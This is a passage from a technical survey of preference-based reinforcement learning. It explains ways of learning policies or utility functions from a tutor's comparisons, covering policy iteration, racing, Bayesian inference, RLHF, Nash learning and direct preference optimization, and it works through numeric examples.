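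*Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) applies this theory to decision processes. Its double oracle algorithm solves the game for a short list of policies, adds the best reply to the current solution and repeats. The optimal policy may have to be random, as in the table. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2016) develops a version for a learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities. It adapts fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past choices.

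Allowing random plans also makes the problem easier to solve. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, showed that finding the best plan takes polynomial time if the plan can be random but is NP-hard if it must be deterministic. A hospital that is unwilling to choose treatments by lottery, for example, would face the harder problem.

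Ordinal tree search and ordinal Q-networks seem to have had little follow-up in 2025 and 2026, but skew-symmetric preferences are now used to train language models, where people's comparisons of answers can form cycles. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a model that represents each answer as a list of coordinates. In the simplest case, there are two coordinates and each answer is a point on a circle. One answer beats another if it is less than half a turn ahead of it, so three evenly spaced answers form a cycle, which no single utility could represent. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) uses a similar model and limits the rank of its preference matrix, so the learner has fewer unknowns to estimate. Both models describe comparisons between pairs of answers and don't need a graded scale of rewards.

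## Learning from preferences without a utility function

Counting wins between single rewards requires a reward from the environment at every step. Often the learner has only a tutor who picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. Learning methods usually fit a utility function to the tutor's choices and then maximize it. Some methods instead learn a policy directly from the comparisons, which lets them handle preferences that no utility function fits.

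### A decision process with preferences

The two surveys of the field begin with an ordinary decision process and remove the reward. In 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz replaced it with a relation between trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For any two trajectories, one is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Because tutors make mistakes, the 2017 survey replaced this relation with the probability ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) that the tutor prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂. The learner doesn't know ρ and sees only answers drawn from it.

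The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which ρ depends only on the difference between two utilities. In general, ρ can represent circular preferences. For example, a tutor could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time.

Wirth and colleagues note two common simplifications: ignoring the tutor's errors and assuming that the tutor always strictly prefers one trajectory to the other. The second excludes incomparable pairs.

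In this framework, the learner looks for the policy that complies best with the tutor's preferences. A policy satisfies a preference for τ₁ over τ₂ if it is more likely to produce τ₁ than τ₂. Some preferences are impossible to satisfy under this definition. In the two-state example, a tutor will prefer a risky step that stays in state 1 to a risky step that ends in state 2, but every policy produces the two equally often because chance decides between them. A learner therefore has to separate the policy's choice of actions from the chance outcomes of those actions.

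Preferences can also conflict, so that satisfying one makes another harder to satisfy. Wirth and colleagues suggest giving more weight to preferences between the best trajectories, or to those that involve serious accidents, but all the methods they surveyed weight every preference equally.

### Comparing actions, states and trajectories

A tutor can compare two actions in the same state, two states or two whole trajectories. The easier the judgement is for the tutor, the more work it leaves for the learner:

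| Comparison | What the tutor has to judge | What the learner has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions | where each action leads in the long run | what to do in states without answers |
| Two states | how well things can go from each state | which actions lead to the better states |
| Two trajectories | the behaviour just shown | which steps account for the judgement |

When a tutor compares actions, the preference depends on how far ahead the tutor looks. In the two-state example, a tutor who considers only the next reward prefers the risky action, because the best reward beats the middle one. If the middle reward is worth m = 0.9, a tutor who considers the long run prefers the steady action. Short-term preferences are hard to use because they don't show how a gain in one state compares with a loss in another. With long-term preferences, the learner only has to pick the preferred action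 in each state, but the tutor must predict what the learner will do later.

Comparing states is slightly easier for the tutor. According to Wirth and colleagues, a learner with long-term state preferences only has to find the best next state and make it as likely as possible. This advice fails in the two-state example. State 1 is better than state 2 for every m, so the learner would always choose the steady policy, even at m = 0.5, where the risky policy earns more. Comparing states leaves out the reward in this example because the reward is attached to the action. The advice is safe if actions have deterministic outcomes and the states capture everything of value.

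Chess annotators judge both moves and positions. They mark moves on a scale from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and use other symbols to show which side is ahead. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that an excellent move can still leave the player in a bad position, for example when it is the only move that avoids immediate defeat.

Trajectory comparisons are the most widely used type of preference feedback, because the tutor can judge what happened without predicting anything. The learner must then work out which steps led to the preference, which is the credit assignment problem. This is especially hard if the trajectories start in different states, because the preferred one may just have had an easier start. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle such comparisons.

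### From trajectories to policies

Even a tutor who ranks trajectories perfectly has not yet ranked policies, because chance lets each policy produce many trajectories. Wirth and Fürnkranz list three ways to get from one ranking to the other:

- Dominance: policy π₁ is better if each of its trajectories is at least as good as every trajectory of π₂.
- Stochastic dominance: π₁ is better if, for every trajectory T, it is at least as likely as π₂ to produce something as good as T.
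- Probabilistic dominance: π₁ is better if a random trajectory of π₁ beats a random trajectory of π₂ more often than it loses.

Suppose the tutor in the two-state example ranks trajectories by discounted return, with the worst reward set to 0 and the best to 1. Every steady trajectory from state 1 is worth 2m. A risky trajectory is worth between 1.33 (if the learner falls into state 2 at every opportunity) and 2 (if it never does).

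| Rule | m = 0.5 | m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | risky | no verdict |
| Stochastic dominance | risky | no verdict |
| Probabilistic dominance | risky, with 100% of wins | steady, with 75% of wins |

At m = 0.5, the steady trajectory is worth 1.0, and even the worst risky trajectory beats it. At m = 0.9, the steady trajectory is worth 1.8, and a risky one beats it only by staying in state 1 on both of its first two moves, which happens a quarter of the time. In comparisons of single rewards, the risky policy wins 80% of the time for every m. Comparing whole trajectories works better here because the tutor weighs the good steps against the bad ones before answering.

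Dominance rarely helps in choosing between policies. If every policy takes every action with some probability, each can produce the other's trajectories, so dominance never ranks one above the other.

Stochastic dominance is harder to define when some trajectories are incomparable. Fürnkranz and colleagues use a generalization based on the probability, for each trajectory, that a policy produces that trajectory or a better one. Their example has four trajectories, which we can read as outcomes of cancer treatment. "Gentle" means low toxicity and a large tumour, and "harsh" means the reverse, so neither is better than the other.

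| Outcome | Policy P | Policy Q | P gives this or better | Q gives this or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad on both | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gentle | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Harsh | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Good on both | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that P dominates Q, which is plainly right, but the same test can give a doubtful result. Suppose one policy gives "good on both" half the time and "bad on both" otherwise, while another gives "gentle" and "harsh" half the time each. The chances of "gentle or better", "harsh or better" and "good on both" are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for the first policy and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the second, so the first dominates. Yet the second policy never gives the worst outcome, and a doctor who considers the two middle outcomes nearly as good as the best one would choose it. Also comparing the chances of "anything better than bad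 on both" would remove the problem, because that chance is 1 for the second policy and only 0.5 for the first.

Probabilistic dominance ranks every pair of policies, or calls them tied, but it can go round in a circle. Suppose a tutor ranks nine trajectories from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and each of three policies produces three of them with equal probability:

| Policy | Ranks of its trajectories | Result |
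|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | beats B in 5 of 9 pairings |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | beats C in 5 of 9 pairings |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | beats A in 5 of 9 pairings |

The tutor's ranking of trajectories is consistent and contains no mistakes. The cycle arises only when we use that ranking to rank policies.

The surveys classify methods by how they deal with this. In 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz distinguished relational methods, which compare policies with each other, from value-based ones, which attach numbers to policies, states or actions. The 2017 survey goes by what the learner estimates:

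| Method | Class in 2013 | What the learner estimates (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-based policy iteration | value-based | a preference model for actions |
| Policy ranking | relational | a policy |
| Bayesian policy inference | relational | a policy |
| Fitting a score to trajectories | value-based | a utility function |

Policy iteration is clearer in the later scheme, where the only "values" are ones and zeros that record which of two actions won.

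### Preference-based policy iteration

Fürnkranz and colleagues adapted an existing method that improves a policy by simulation. Starting from a random policy, the learner repeats these steps:

1. It picks a sample of states.
2. In each one, it tries every action several times. After the first action, it follows its current policy to the end. These simulated trajectories are called roll-outs.
3. For each pair of actions, it compares their roll-outs. If one action wins significantly more often, the learner records that it is better in that state.
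4. It trains one classifier for each pair of actions, which predicts from the state which of the two is better. With k actions, there are k(k − 1)/2 classifiers.
5. The new policy lets the classifiers vote in each state and takes the action with the most votes.

Each classifier splits one vote between two doses. Suppose the low dose gets 0.6 of the vote against medium, medium gets 0.7 against high, and high gets 0.6 against low. These predictions form a cycle, but the totals are 1.0 for low, 1.1 for medium and 0.9 for high, so the policy chooses the medium dose.

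The first case study used numeric rewards, so that Fürnkranz and colleagues could compare their method with the original one. The tasks were balancing a pendulum on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. The original method learns from a state only if one action is significantly better than all the others. The preference-based version needs just one pair with a clear winner, and so can use many more of the sampled states:

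| Task | Usable states, original method | Usable states, pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 3 actions | 59% | 74% |
| Pendulum, 9 actions | 27% | 78% |
| Car, 3 actions | 32% | 45% |
| Car, 9 actions | 15% | 54% |

As the number of actions grew, the original method found a good policy less often, while the pairwise method's best success rate hardly changed. A control version used the same pairwise classifiers but trained them only on comparisons with the best action. It did worse than the full pairwise method, so the gain came from comparisons between inferior actions, which the original method discards.

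The second case study was the simulated cancer trial, with four possible doses. The learner compared ten pairs of roll-outs for each pair of doses and applied a sign test, which counts wins and ignores their size. The resulting policy had a low death rate and a combination of toxicity and tumour size that no random mixture of the fixed doses could match.

Because this learner ignores the size of a win, it can fail to recognize a good policy. In the two-state example with m = 0.9, if the current policy is risky, a roll-out that begins with one steady step beats one that begins with a risky step about 64% of the time. With ten comparisons, a one-sided test at the 10% significance level would detect this difference only about 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly 60 comparisons.

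Once the learner has become steady, comparing roll-outs no longer shows which action is better. A steady roll-out is then worth 1.8, and one that starts with a risky step is worth 1.9 or 1.45 with equal probability. Each action wins half the comparisons, although the steady one is better by 0.125 on average. The learner discards its old training examples in every round, so its next policy would depend on chance.

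Oddly, a less reliable tutor would help here. A tutor with precision c = 5 often misjudges the steady action's narrow loss of 1.8 to 1.9 but rarely misjudges its clear win over 1.45, and so picks the steady action about 61% of the time. As in the method of Weng and colleagues, the errors carry information about the size of the differences, because the tutor misjudges small ones more often.

The method also needs far more comparisons than a doctor could make, though a program could supply them. Four doses make six pairs, so ten comparisons per pair means 60 per state in every round, or 60,000 for a thousand states. Each comparison concerns only one pair of actions in one state. In ordinary Q-learning, the value equation lets the learner use what it finds out about one state to update its estimates for neighbouring states. Fürnkranz and colleagues name the lack of a preference-based equivalent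 as the main obstacle to a Q-learning version. They also leave open when choosing the locally preferred action in each state gives the best overall policy.

A later algorithm by Wirth and Fürnkranz learns more from each of the tutor's answers. It estimates how likely each choice along a trajectory is to have caused the answer, and updates all the states involved. However, it stores its estimates in a table, so it can't generalize to states it has never visited.

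Policy iteration also assumes a simulator that the learner can restart from any state. This assumption is reasonable for a pendulum, but a clinician cannot return a patient to the third month of treatment and try another dose.

### Ranking policies in a race

Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared whole policies, so their learner does not need to assign credit to individual actions. As Wirth and Fürnkranz describe it, the method combines an evolutionary search with a race. Each policy has a list of parameters, such as the weights that turn toxicity and tumour size into a dose. The search draws a group of parameter lists at random, ranks the resulting policies, shifts its sampling towards the highest-ranked ones and draws again. The search uses only this ranking, so it needs no numeric scores.

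The race produces that order from trajectories generated by every candidate. The tutor compares the trajectories in pairs, and the learner records how often each candidate beats each of the others, counting incomparable trajectories as half a win for each side. The learner also calculates a margin of error for each win rate with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of outcomes. Once the range within that margin excludes 50%, the pair is settled, and the learner can use its remaining comparisons on closer pairs.

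For a true winning probability p and 95% confidence, settling a single pair takes roughly

n = ln(40) / ( 2 · (p − ½)² )

comparisons. At m = 0.9, the steady policy beats the risky one 75% of the time, so about 30 are enough. At 60% the number is about 185, and for the policies in the circle above, which win 5 times in 9, it is about 600. Seven candidates make 21 pairs. If most of them win around 60% of the time, one generation can take a few thousand comparisons, though dropping clear winners and losers early saves some.

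Wirth and colleagues point out that the learner can't reuse old answers for the next generation, because its policies are new. The method therefore needs a great many answers, though it makes few assumptions about the tutor. It also relies on the designer to choose a family of policies that contains a good one.

### Inferring the policy the tutor has in mind

Learning from fewer answers requires stronger assumptions. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) assumes that the tutor has a target policy in mind and picks whichever trajectory looks more like it. For example, a person may recognize good riding without being able to demonstrate it.

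The learner shows two short trajectories from the same state. For any candidate policy θ, let d(τ, θ) be the average distance between trajectory τ and the trajectories that θ would produce from there. The distance adds up the differences between states and between actions at every step. If θ is the target, the probability that the tutor prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

Φ( ( d(τ₂, θ) − d(τ₁, θ) ) / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the one in the Bradley–Terry model, and σ sets how often the tutor errs.

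The learner starts with a bell-shaped prior over the policy's parameters. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to multiply the probability of each policy by the probability that a tutor with that policy as the target would have given the same answer. The updated distribution has no simple formula, so the learner draws samples from it, using its slope to find likely policies faster. It finally adopts the most probable policy in its sample. Every answer gives information about all policies, unlike in a race.

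This model is also less affected by luck. Suppose the target in the two-state example is the steady policy, with the steady action coded as 0 and the risky one as 1. After two steps, a lucky risky trajectory has never left state 1, but its distance from the target is 2 because both its actions differ. With σ = 1, the tutor rejects it 98% of the time, even though it collected better rewards.

But the tutor must already know what to do. A doctor who can recognize a good outcome without knowing which doses lead to it has no target policy to compare with. And if the learner discovered a policy better than the target, the tutor would rate it lower for being different. For a given target, each trajectory also gets a single score, so the distances amount to a hidden utility function and the model can't represent circular preferences.

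Wilson and colleagues tested the method on four control tasks, including the car in the valley and a bicycle, and it found good policies on all of them. For swinging up a two-part arm, 25 random queries were enough. The car task took more than 500 random queries, compared with 50 well-chosen ones.

These numbers are small compared with those for a race, but the conditions were close to ideal. The tutor was a program that knew the target policy and answered using the same distance formula that the learner assumed. In the bicycle task, the learner asked only about starting positions close to upright, because from most others no policy can prevent a fall. Wirth and colleagues add that a meaningful distance is hard to define in many tasks. On a bicycle, two trajectories can be almost identical until one ends in a crash.

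### Policies that no rival beats

Researchers who train language models have returned to comparing policies with each other. The usual practice is to fit a utility function to people's choices between answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that this forces the choices into a single ranking, although real preferences may form cycles. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the utility function with a preference model P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer y to answer y′ for the prompt x.

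Like the classifiers in preference-based policy iteration, this preference model compares actions in a state, with the prompt as the state and the answers as actions. It is more practical because the learner gives one complete answer to each prompt, so there are no later steps to simulate. Also, once the model has been trained on people's choices, it can make any number of further comparisons without more human input.

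One policy beats another if people prefer its answers at least half the time on average, which is probabilistic dominance again. To deal with cycles, the method looks for the minimax winner, which has the best result against its strongest rival:

π* = arg max over π of ( min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ).

Any policy wins 50% of comparisons against itself, so its minimum win rate against any opponent can't exceed 50%. The minimax theorem guarantees that some random mixture of policies reaches this limit. When two competitors both use that mixture, neither can gain by changing policy, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

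This differs from maximizing a utility when, for example, people prefer answer X to Y 55% of the time, Y to Z 60% and Z to X 75%. Such a cycle can arise even if each person ranks the answers consistently, because different people rank them differently.

| Answer | Average share of wins | Probability at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 25% |
| Y | 52.5% | 62.5% |
| Z | 57.5% | 12.5% |

If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers by their share of wins, so a learner that maximizes the fitted utility always gives Z. A rival that always gives Y would beat this learner 60% of the time, whereas no rival beats the equilibrium mixture more than half the time.

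The learner can look for the equilibrium by self-play, improving its answers against those of its current or earlier versions. Simply switching to the best reply each time doesn't work here. X is the best reply to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the learner would cycle through them forever.

In practice, developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this training. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the answer probabilities have shifted. At equilibrium, each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(w/β), where w is its chance of beating the learner's own answers. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), which studies risk-sensitive versions of these games, restates the main theoretical benefit, that the penalized game has exactly one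 equilibrium. However, the penalty makes the guarantee against rivals approximate. A large β keeps the learner close to the reference policy even if people clearly prefer something else.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues first studied this kind of learning in 2023 and reduced it to a game with numeric rewards. Two later analyses added the penalty. One assumed that the learner knows the preference model, and the other assumed that the model belongs to a known finite set. The two 2026 methods that use generalized forms of skew-symmetric preferences continue this work by restricting the form of the preference model.

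An equilibrium policy, like other rules based on the probability of winning, does not account for how strongly people prefer an answer. An answer that 55% of people slightly prefer still beats the alternative, even if the other 45% find it harmful.

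## Learning a utility function from comparisons

A utility function gives every trajectory a number. The difference between two numbers can represent how strongly a tutor prefers one behaviour to another, which rules based on the probability of winning cannot do. The function can also score trajectories the tutor has never seen, so the learner can practise thousands of times between questions.

### The loop

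Most of these methods repeat the same steps, which Wirth and colleagues set out in the 2017 survey:

1. The learner follows its current policy and records some trajectories.
2. It shows two of them to the tutor, who picks the better one.
3. It fits a utility function to all the answers so far.
4. It improves its policy, using the fitted utility as if it were the reward, and starts again.

In their survey, Wirth and colleagues use the word "reward" only for something fixed, because the fitted utility can change with every new answer. They add that a numeric utility always exists if every pair of trajectories can be compared. This also requires that the preferences contain no cycles, which they take for granted.

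The steps in the two-state example are the steady action, the risky action and the only action in state 2. We can fix the utilities of the last two at 1 and 0, which leaves only m, the utility of the steady action, to learn. Suppose the tutor compares two steady steps with a risky step followed by a step in state 2. Without discounting, the totals are 2m and 1, so a tutor who always picks the two steady steps shows only that m is above 0.5. To choose a policy, the learner needs to know whether m is above 0.8. Comparing five steady steps with four risky ones and one in state 2 would show this, because the totals are then 5m and 4.

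### Loss functions

To fit the utilities, the learner needs a loss function, which measures how badly a set of utilities matches the tutor's answers. Let d be the utility of the trajectory the tutor preferred minus the utility of the other one. If d is positive, the fitted utilities agree with the answer, and if it is negative, they contradict it. The table gives the main loss functions in the survey, with their scale settings at 1:

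| Loss | Formula | d = 2 | d = −2 | d = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 0 if d > 0, otherwise 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Two-slope | −d if d > 0, otherwise −2d | −2 | 4 | 20 |
| Sigmoid | −ln S(d), where S(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) | 0.13 | 2.13 | 10.0 |
| Cumulative normal | −ln Φ(d/√2) | 0.08 | 2.54 | 27.9 |
| Combined, for 10 answers | −ln(0.9 + 0.1·S(d)) if d > 0, otherwise −ln(0.1·S(d)) | 0.01 | 4.43 | 12.3 |

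The rows use different units, so only changes in loss within a row are meaningful. The 0/1 loss counts contradictions regardless of their size. It is hard to minimize because a small change in the utilities usually doesn't change the count. The hinge loss stops decreasing once an answer's margin reaches 1, while the two-slope loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows. The sigmoid loss gives the Bradley–Terry model again.

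The survey's claim that S-shaped curves limit the effect of large gaps holds only for answers that agree with the utilities. When an answer contradicts them, the loss grows without limit, in proportion to the gap for the sigmoid and roughly with its square for the cumulative normal. One careless click on an easy question can therefore distort the fit badly. Wirth (2017) found in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that noise was the most substantial problem with human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the sigmoid loss at about 3.

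*Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) introduced the combined loss. (The survey's table prints the 0/1 part of this formula with its inequality reversed.) The loss is designed so that satisfying one more preference always reduces it more than widening the margins of others. This guarantee holds for the margins of satisfied preferences but not for those of contradicted ones. With ten answers, two narrow contradictions add about 6 to the loss in total, while a single contradiction with a gap of −20 adds about 22, so minimizing the loss would favor the two narrow ones.

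The loss functions also differ in what they learn from an inconsistent tutor. Suppose the tutor answers the same question ten times, and nothing else restricts the utilities. The best-fitting gap between the two options is then:

| Loss | 9 of 10 answers agree | 6 of 10 answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | any positive gap | any positive gap |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 |
| Two-slope | as large as possible | 0 |
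| Sigmoid | 2.2 | 0.41 |
| Cumulative normal | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| Combined | just above 0 | just above 0 |

Only the sigmoid and the cumulative normal turn the tutor's error rate into a strength of preference. The hinge loss gives the same utility gap whether the majority is clear or narrow. The two-slope loss gives the options equal utility unless more than two thirds of the answers agree, because a contradiction raises the loss twice as much as an agreement lowers it.

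### Credit assignment

The tutor judges a whole trajectory, but the learner has to choose individual actions. How the learner uses those judgments to choose actions depends on what the utility function scores.

A value-based utility scores a state by how well things can go from there. By comparing states, the tutor has already done the credit assignment. The learner picks the action whose next state has the highest expected utility, so it needs the transition probabilities. The state must contain everything relevant to the future (the usual Markov assumption). These scores are hard to reuse because they depend on the environment and on how the learner will act later. If a bridge closes, for example, the value of every state that relied on it changes.

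A return-based utility scores the whole trajectory from a few summary features, such as peak toxicity and final tumour size. It doesn't divide the score among the steps, so the tutor's judgement need not satisfy the Markov assumption. But without a score for each step, the learner can't use Q-learning and has to try complete policies and compare their overall scores.

A reward-based utility scores each step and adds up the scores, so standard reinforcement learning works. Fitting the utility to comparisons assigns credit to individual steps, because steps that occur in both trajectories cancel out. Suppose two trajectories in the two-state example both begin with a risky step, then one takes a second risky step and the other continues in state 2. The tutor's answer is evidence only about how a risky step compares with a step in state 2. Over many comparisons, the learner can separate the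 contributions of different steps, except for steps that always occur together.

This requires the tutor's judgement to be a sum of step scores, each depending only on the current state and action. The doctor who judges treatments only by their worst month breaks that assumption, unless the state includes the worst toxicity so far. Wirth and colleagues warn that the assumption also fails when the tutor knows more than the state records. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient looks unwell even though the test results are normal.

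Reward-based utilities are easier to transfer to new environments than value-based ones, because they don't depend on the transition probabilities. They are often simpler too. For example, "don't fall off the bicycle" is a short rule, while the value of each lean and steering angle depends on the bicycle's physics.

### From robots in a maze to video games

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, wanted to train robot swarms without a simulator, because simulating a swarm takes a lot of computation and no two robots are alike. The robot records its eight infrared sensors and two motors at every step, groups similar readings into clusters, and describes each run by the share of time it spent in each cluster. It learns a return-based utility by fitting one weight per cluster to the tutor's rankings, using a hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. The robot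 then tries variations of its policy without the tutor and scores them with the fitted utility, plus a bonus for behaviour unlike its earlier demonstrations. It demonstrates the best one, and the tutor ranks it among the earlier ones.

In a maze, the robot reached the goal after showing the tutor 39 policies on average, compared with 140 without a fitted utility. In a task where two robots had to explore an arena together, fitting a utility reduced the number of policies shown about tenfold. The advantage in the maze disappeared when Akrour and colleagues used the weights of the robot's neural network as the utility's features instead of the robot's behaviour.

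Ranking 39 policies can take up to about 170 comparisons, because placing each new policy in the list can take several. The robot also made 70 trial runs before each demonstration, or more than 2,600 runs of up to 2,000 steps each, so the method saves the tutor's time by using much more of the robot's. The experiments used a program in place of the expert and simulated the robots, so they don't show how well the method works with people and real machines. In a successor, *APRIL* (2012), the learner chose its demonstrations more carefully, and about two dozen rankings were enough for the car in the valley and the cancer simulation.

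The 2016 method of Wirth and colleagues uses a reward-based utility. It builds the score of a state from bell-shaped functions, called kernels, centred on states and actions the learner has already tried, so nobody has to design features for each task. In each round, the learner records ten trajectories and asks one question, or two in the first round. It then improves its policy but limits how far each update can move it, which keeps its behaviour varied enough to produce informative comparisons.

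The learner needed about 25 comparisons to balance a bicycle and 40 to swing up a pendulum. After 15 rounds on Acrobot, the two-part arm, the median run reached the goal in 211 steps, compared with 385 for an earlier preference-based method. A linear program with the two-slope loss took less than 0.1 seconds per fit and did about as well as sampling from the combined likelihood, which took 80 to 150 seconds.

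These are very few questions, but a program answered them from the true rewards and never made a mistake. The linear program's good results may depend on these error-free answers, because its loss function can ignore a majority of up to two thirds. Wirth and colleagues also tuned several settings by hand on the same tasks. Somebody without access to the true rewards would need more answers from the tutor to tune them.

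Christiano and colleagues replaced hand-made features and kernels with a deep neural network that predicts a score for each step from the learner's observations. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them, taking three to five seconds per answer. Meanwhile, the learner kept training on the latest version of the utility function. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people saw less than 1% of what the learner did.

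| Method | Task | Feedback | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered sensor readings, 2011 | maze | 39 ranked policies | program |
| Kernels, 2016 | bicycle, pendulum, two-part arm | about 25, 40 and 15 comparisons | program |
| Deep network, 2017 | eight simulated robot tasks | 700 comparisons each | mostly contractors |
| Deep network, 2017 | seven Atari games | 5,500 comparisons each | contractors |
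| Deep network, 2017 | backflip | 900 comparisons | the researchers |

On the robot tasks, the learner nearly matched standard reinforcement learning that used the true reward. With 1,400 answers from an error-free program, it did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the fitted utility gave more guidance because it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. Results on Atari were mixed. In *Qbert*, the learner never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In *Enduro*, a racing game, it beat standard learning because people gave it credit for getting closer to other cars, even before it overtook them.

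The backflip is the most convincing result because nobody had a numeric reward for it. Teaching it took less than an hour of human time, but the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the result from videos.

Clips in these experiments usually started in different states, so a clip may have been preferred only because it had a better start. A reward-based utility partly solves this problem. If a clip wins because the robot was already upright, the fitted reward function assigns high reward to upright positions, and the agent then learns which actions lead to them through reinforcement learning.

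### Later work in control and language models

Later control methods are designed to get more from each answer. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes one that stores all past experience and rescores it whenever the utility changes, so the learner doesn't have to repeat old trials. It also explores without feedback at first, which makes the early clips more varied. Another method uses the fitted utility's predictions as answers when their confidence is high. This saves the tutor's time but can reinforce the utility's errors. On a benchmark with simulated tutors, the 2017 method and the rescoring method both performed well only when the tutor made no mistakes.

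The loop is now best known for its use in language models, where people compare two answers to the same prompt. Abdelkareem and colleagues report that in text summarization, training on preferences matched human judgements of quality better than training on ROUGE, an automatic score based on shared words.

By 2025, developers were combining fitted utilities with rewards that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, describes training on mathematics and programming with rules that test whether an answer is correct. DeepSeek still used utilities fitted to preferences for qualities such as helpfulness, which no rule can test.

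### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a language model can learn from comparisons without a separate utility function. They start from the usual objective, which is to maximize the average utility U minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. The best policy for that objective is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( U(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

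where x is the prompt, y is the answer and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the utility gives

U(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · ln Z(x).

Z(x) is impractical to calculate because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the utilities of two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels out of that difference. The learner can therefore put the policy's probabilities into the sigmoid loss and adjust the policy until it fits the tutor's comparisons. Steps 3 and 4 of the loop become one, and the learner doesn't need reinforcement learning.

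Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and people prefer the first 73% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of 1. With β = 0.5, the trained model will give the first answer about 7.4 times as often as the second, because exp(1/0.5) ≈ 7.4. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000.

If every recorded comparison favours the same answer, the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the utility gap between the two answers grows. Training can then push the rejected answer's probability towards zero whatever the value of β, so the penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model. A separate utility function would also overstate the gap, but developers can limit the gap before they train the policy.

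The method still assumes that a utility exists, so it can't represent circular preferences. It is also harder to apply to control. The cancellation works because both answers respond to the same prompt and the learner's choice fully determines the outcome. If two clips start in different states, the terms for those states don't cancel. When chance affects the next state, a clip's probability no longer depends only on the policy.

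### What comparisons leave undetermined

Several utility functions can fit the same answers perfectly, even if the tutor answers every possible question. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) propose treating this ambiguity as harmless if all the utility functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. If a learner only needs an optimal policy, the utility functions may differ as long as they have the same optimal policies.

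One important case is potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, each step subtracts what the previous step added, so the optimal policies stay the same. In the two-state example with γ = 0.5, suppose Φ is 0 for state 1 and 2 for state 2. Falling into state 2 now earns an extra 1, and the next step loses 2, which discounting reduces to 1. The fall looks like a success on its own, but every complete trajectory from state 1 has the same return as before.

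Comparisons of clips of equal length also can't detect a constant added to the utility of every step. Christiano and colleagues call the position of the rewards "underdetermined" and shift the average to zero. This was safe in their experiments because they had removed early endings from all the tasks. But in the version of the two-state example with a stopping action, subtracting 10 from every reward changes the best choice from continuing to stopping.

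Potential shaping explains the difference. Subtracting 10 from every reward is the same as setting Φ = 20 in both states, since 0.5 × 20 − 20 = −10. But Φ must be 0 in a final state, so shaping would subtract 20 from the reward for stopping, not 10. The values of the steady, risky and stopping choices would then fall from 18, 16 and 9 to −2, −4 and −11, which keeps them in the same order.

A learner therefore doesn't need the one true utility function, only one that works for its purpose. This answers the objection well if the learner stays in the environment where the tutor judged it, but less well if the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues point out that rewards for impossible transitions can take any value without affecting the policy. If a later version of the two-state problem allowed the learner to remain in state 2, the tutor's earlier answers would give no information about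 that step. Asking the tutor about clips of different lengths, or about the new steps, would fill these gaps.

### Judging by regret

The Bradley–Terry model for clips assumes that people add up the rewards they see. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far each decision falls short of the best one available. They call this shortfall regret. For a single step, it is

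V*(s) − Q*(s, a),
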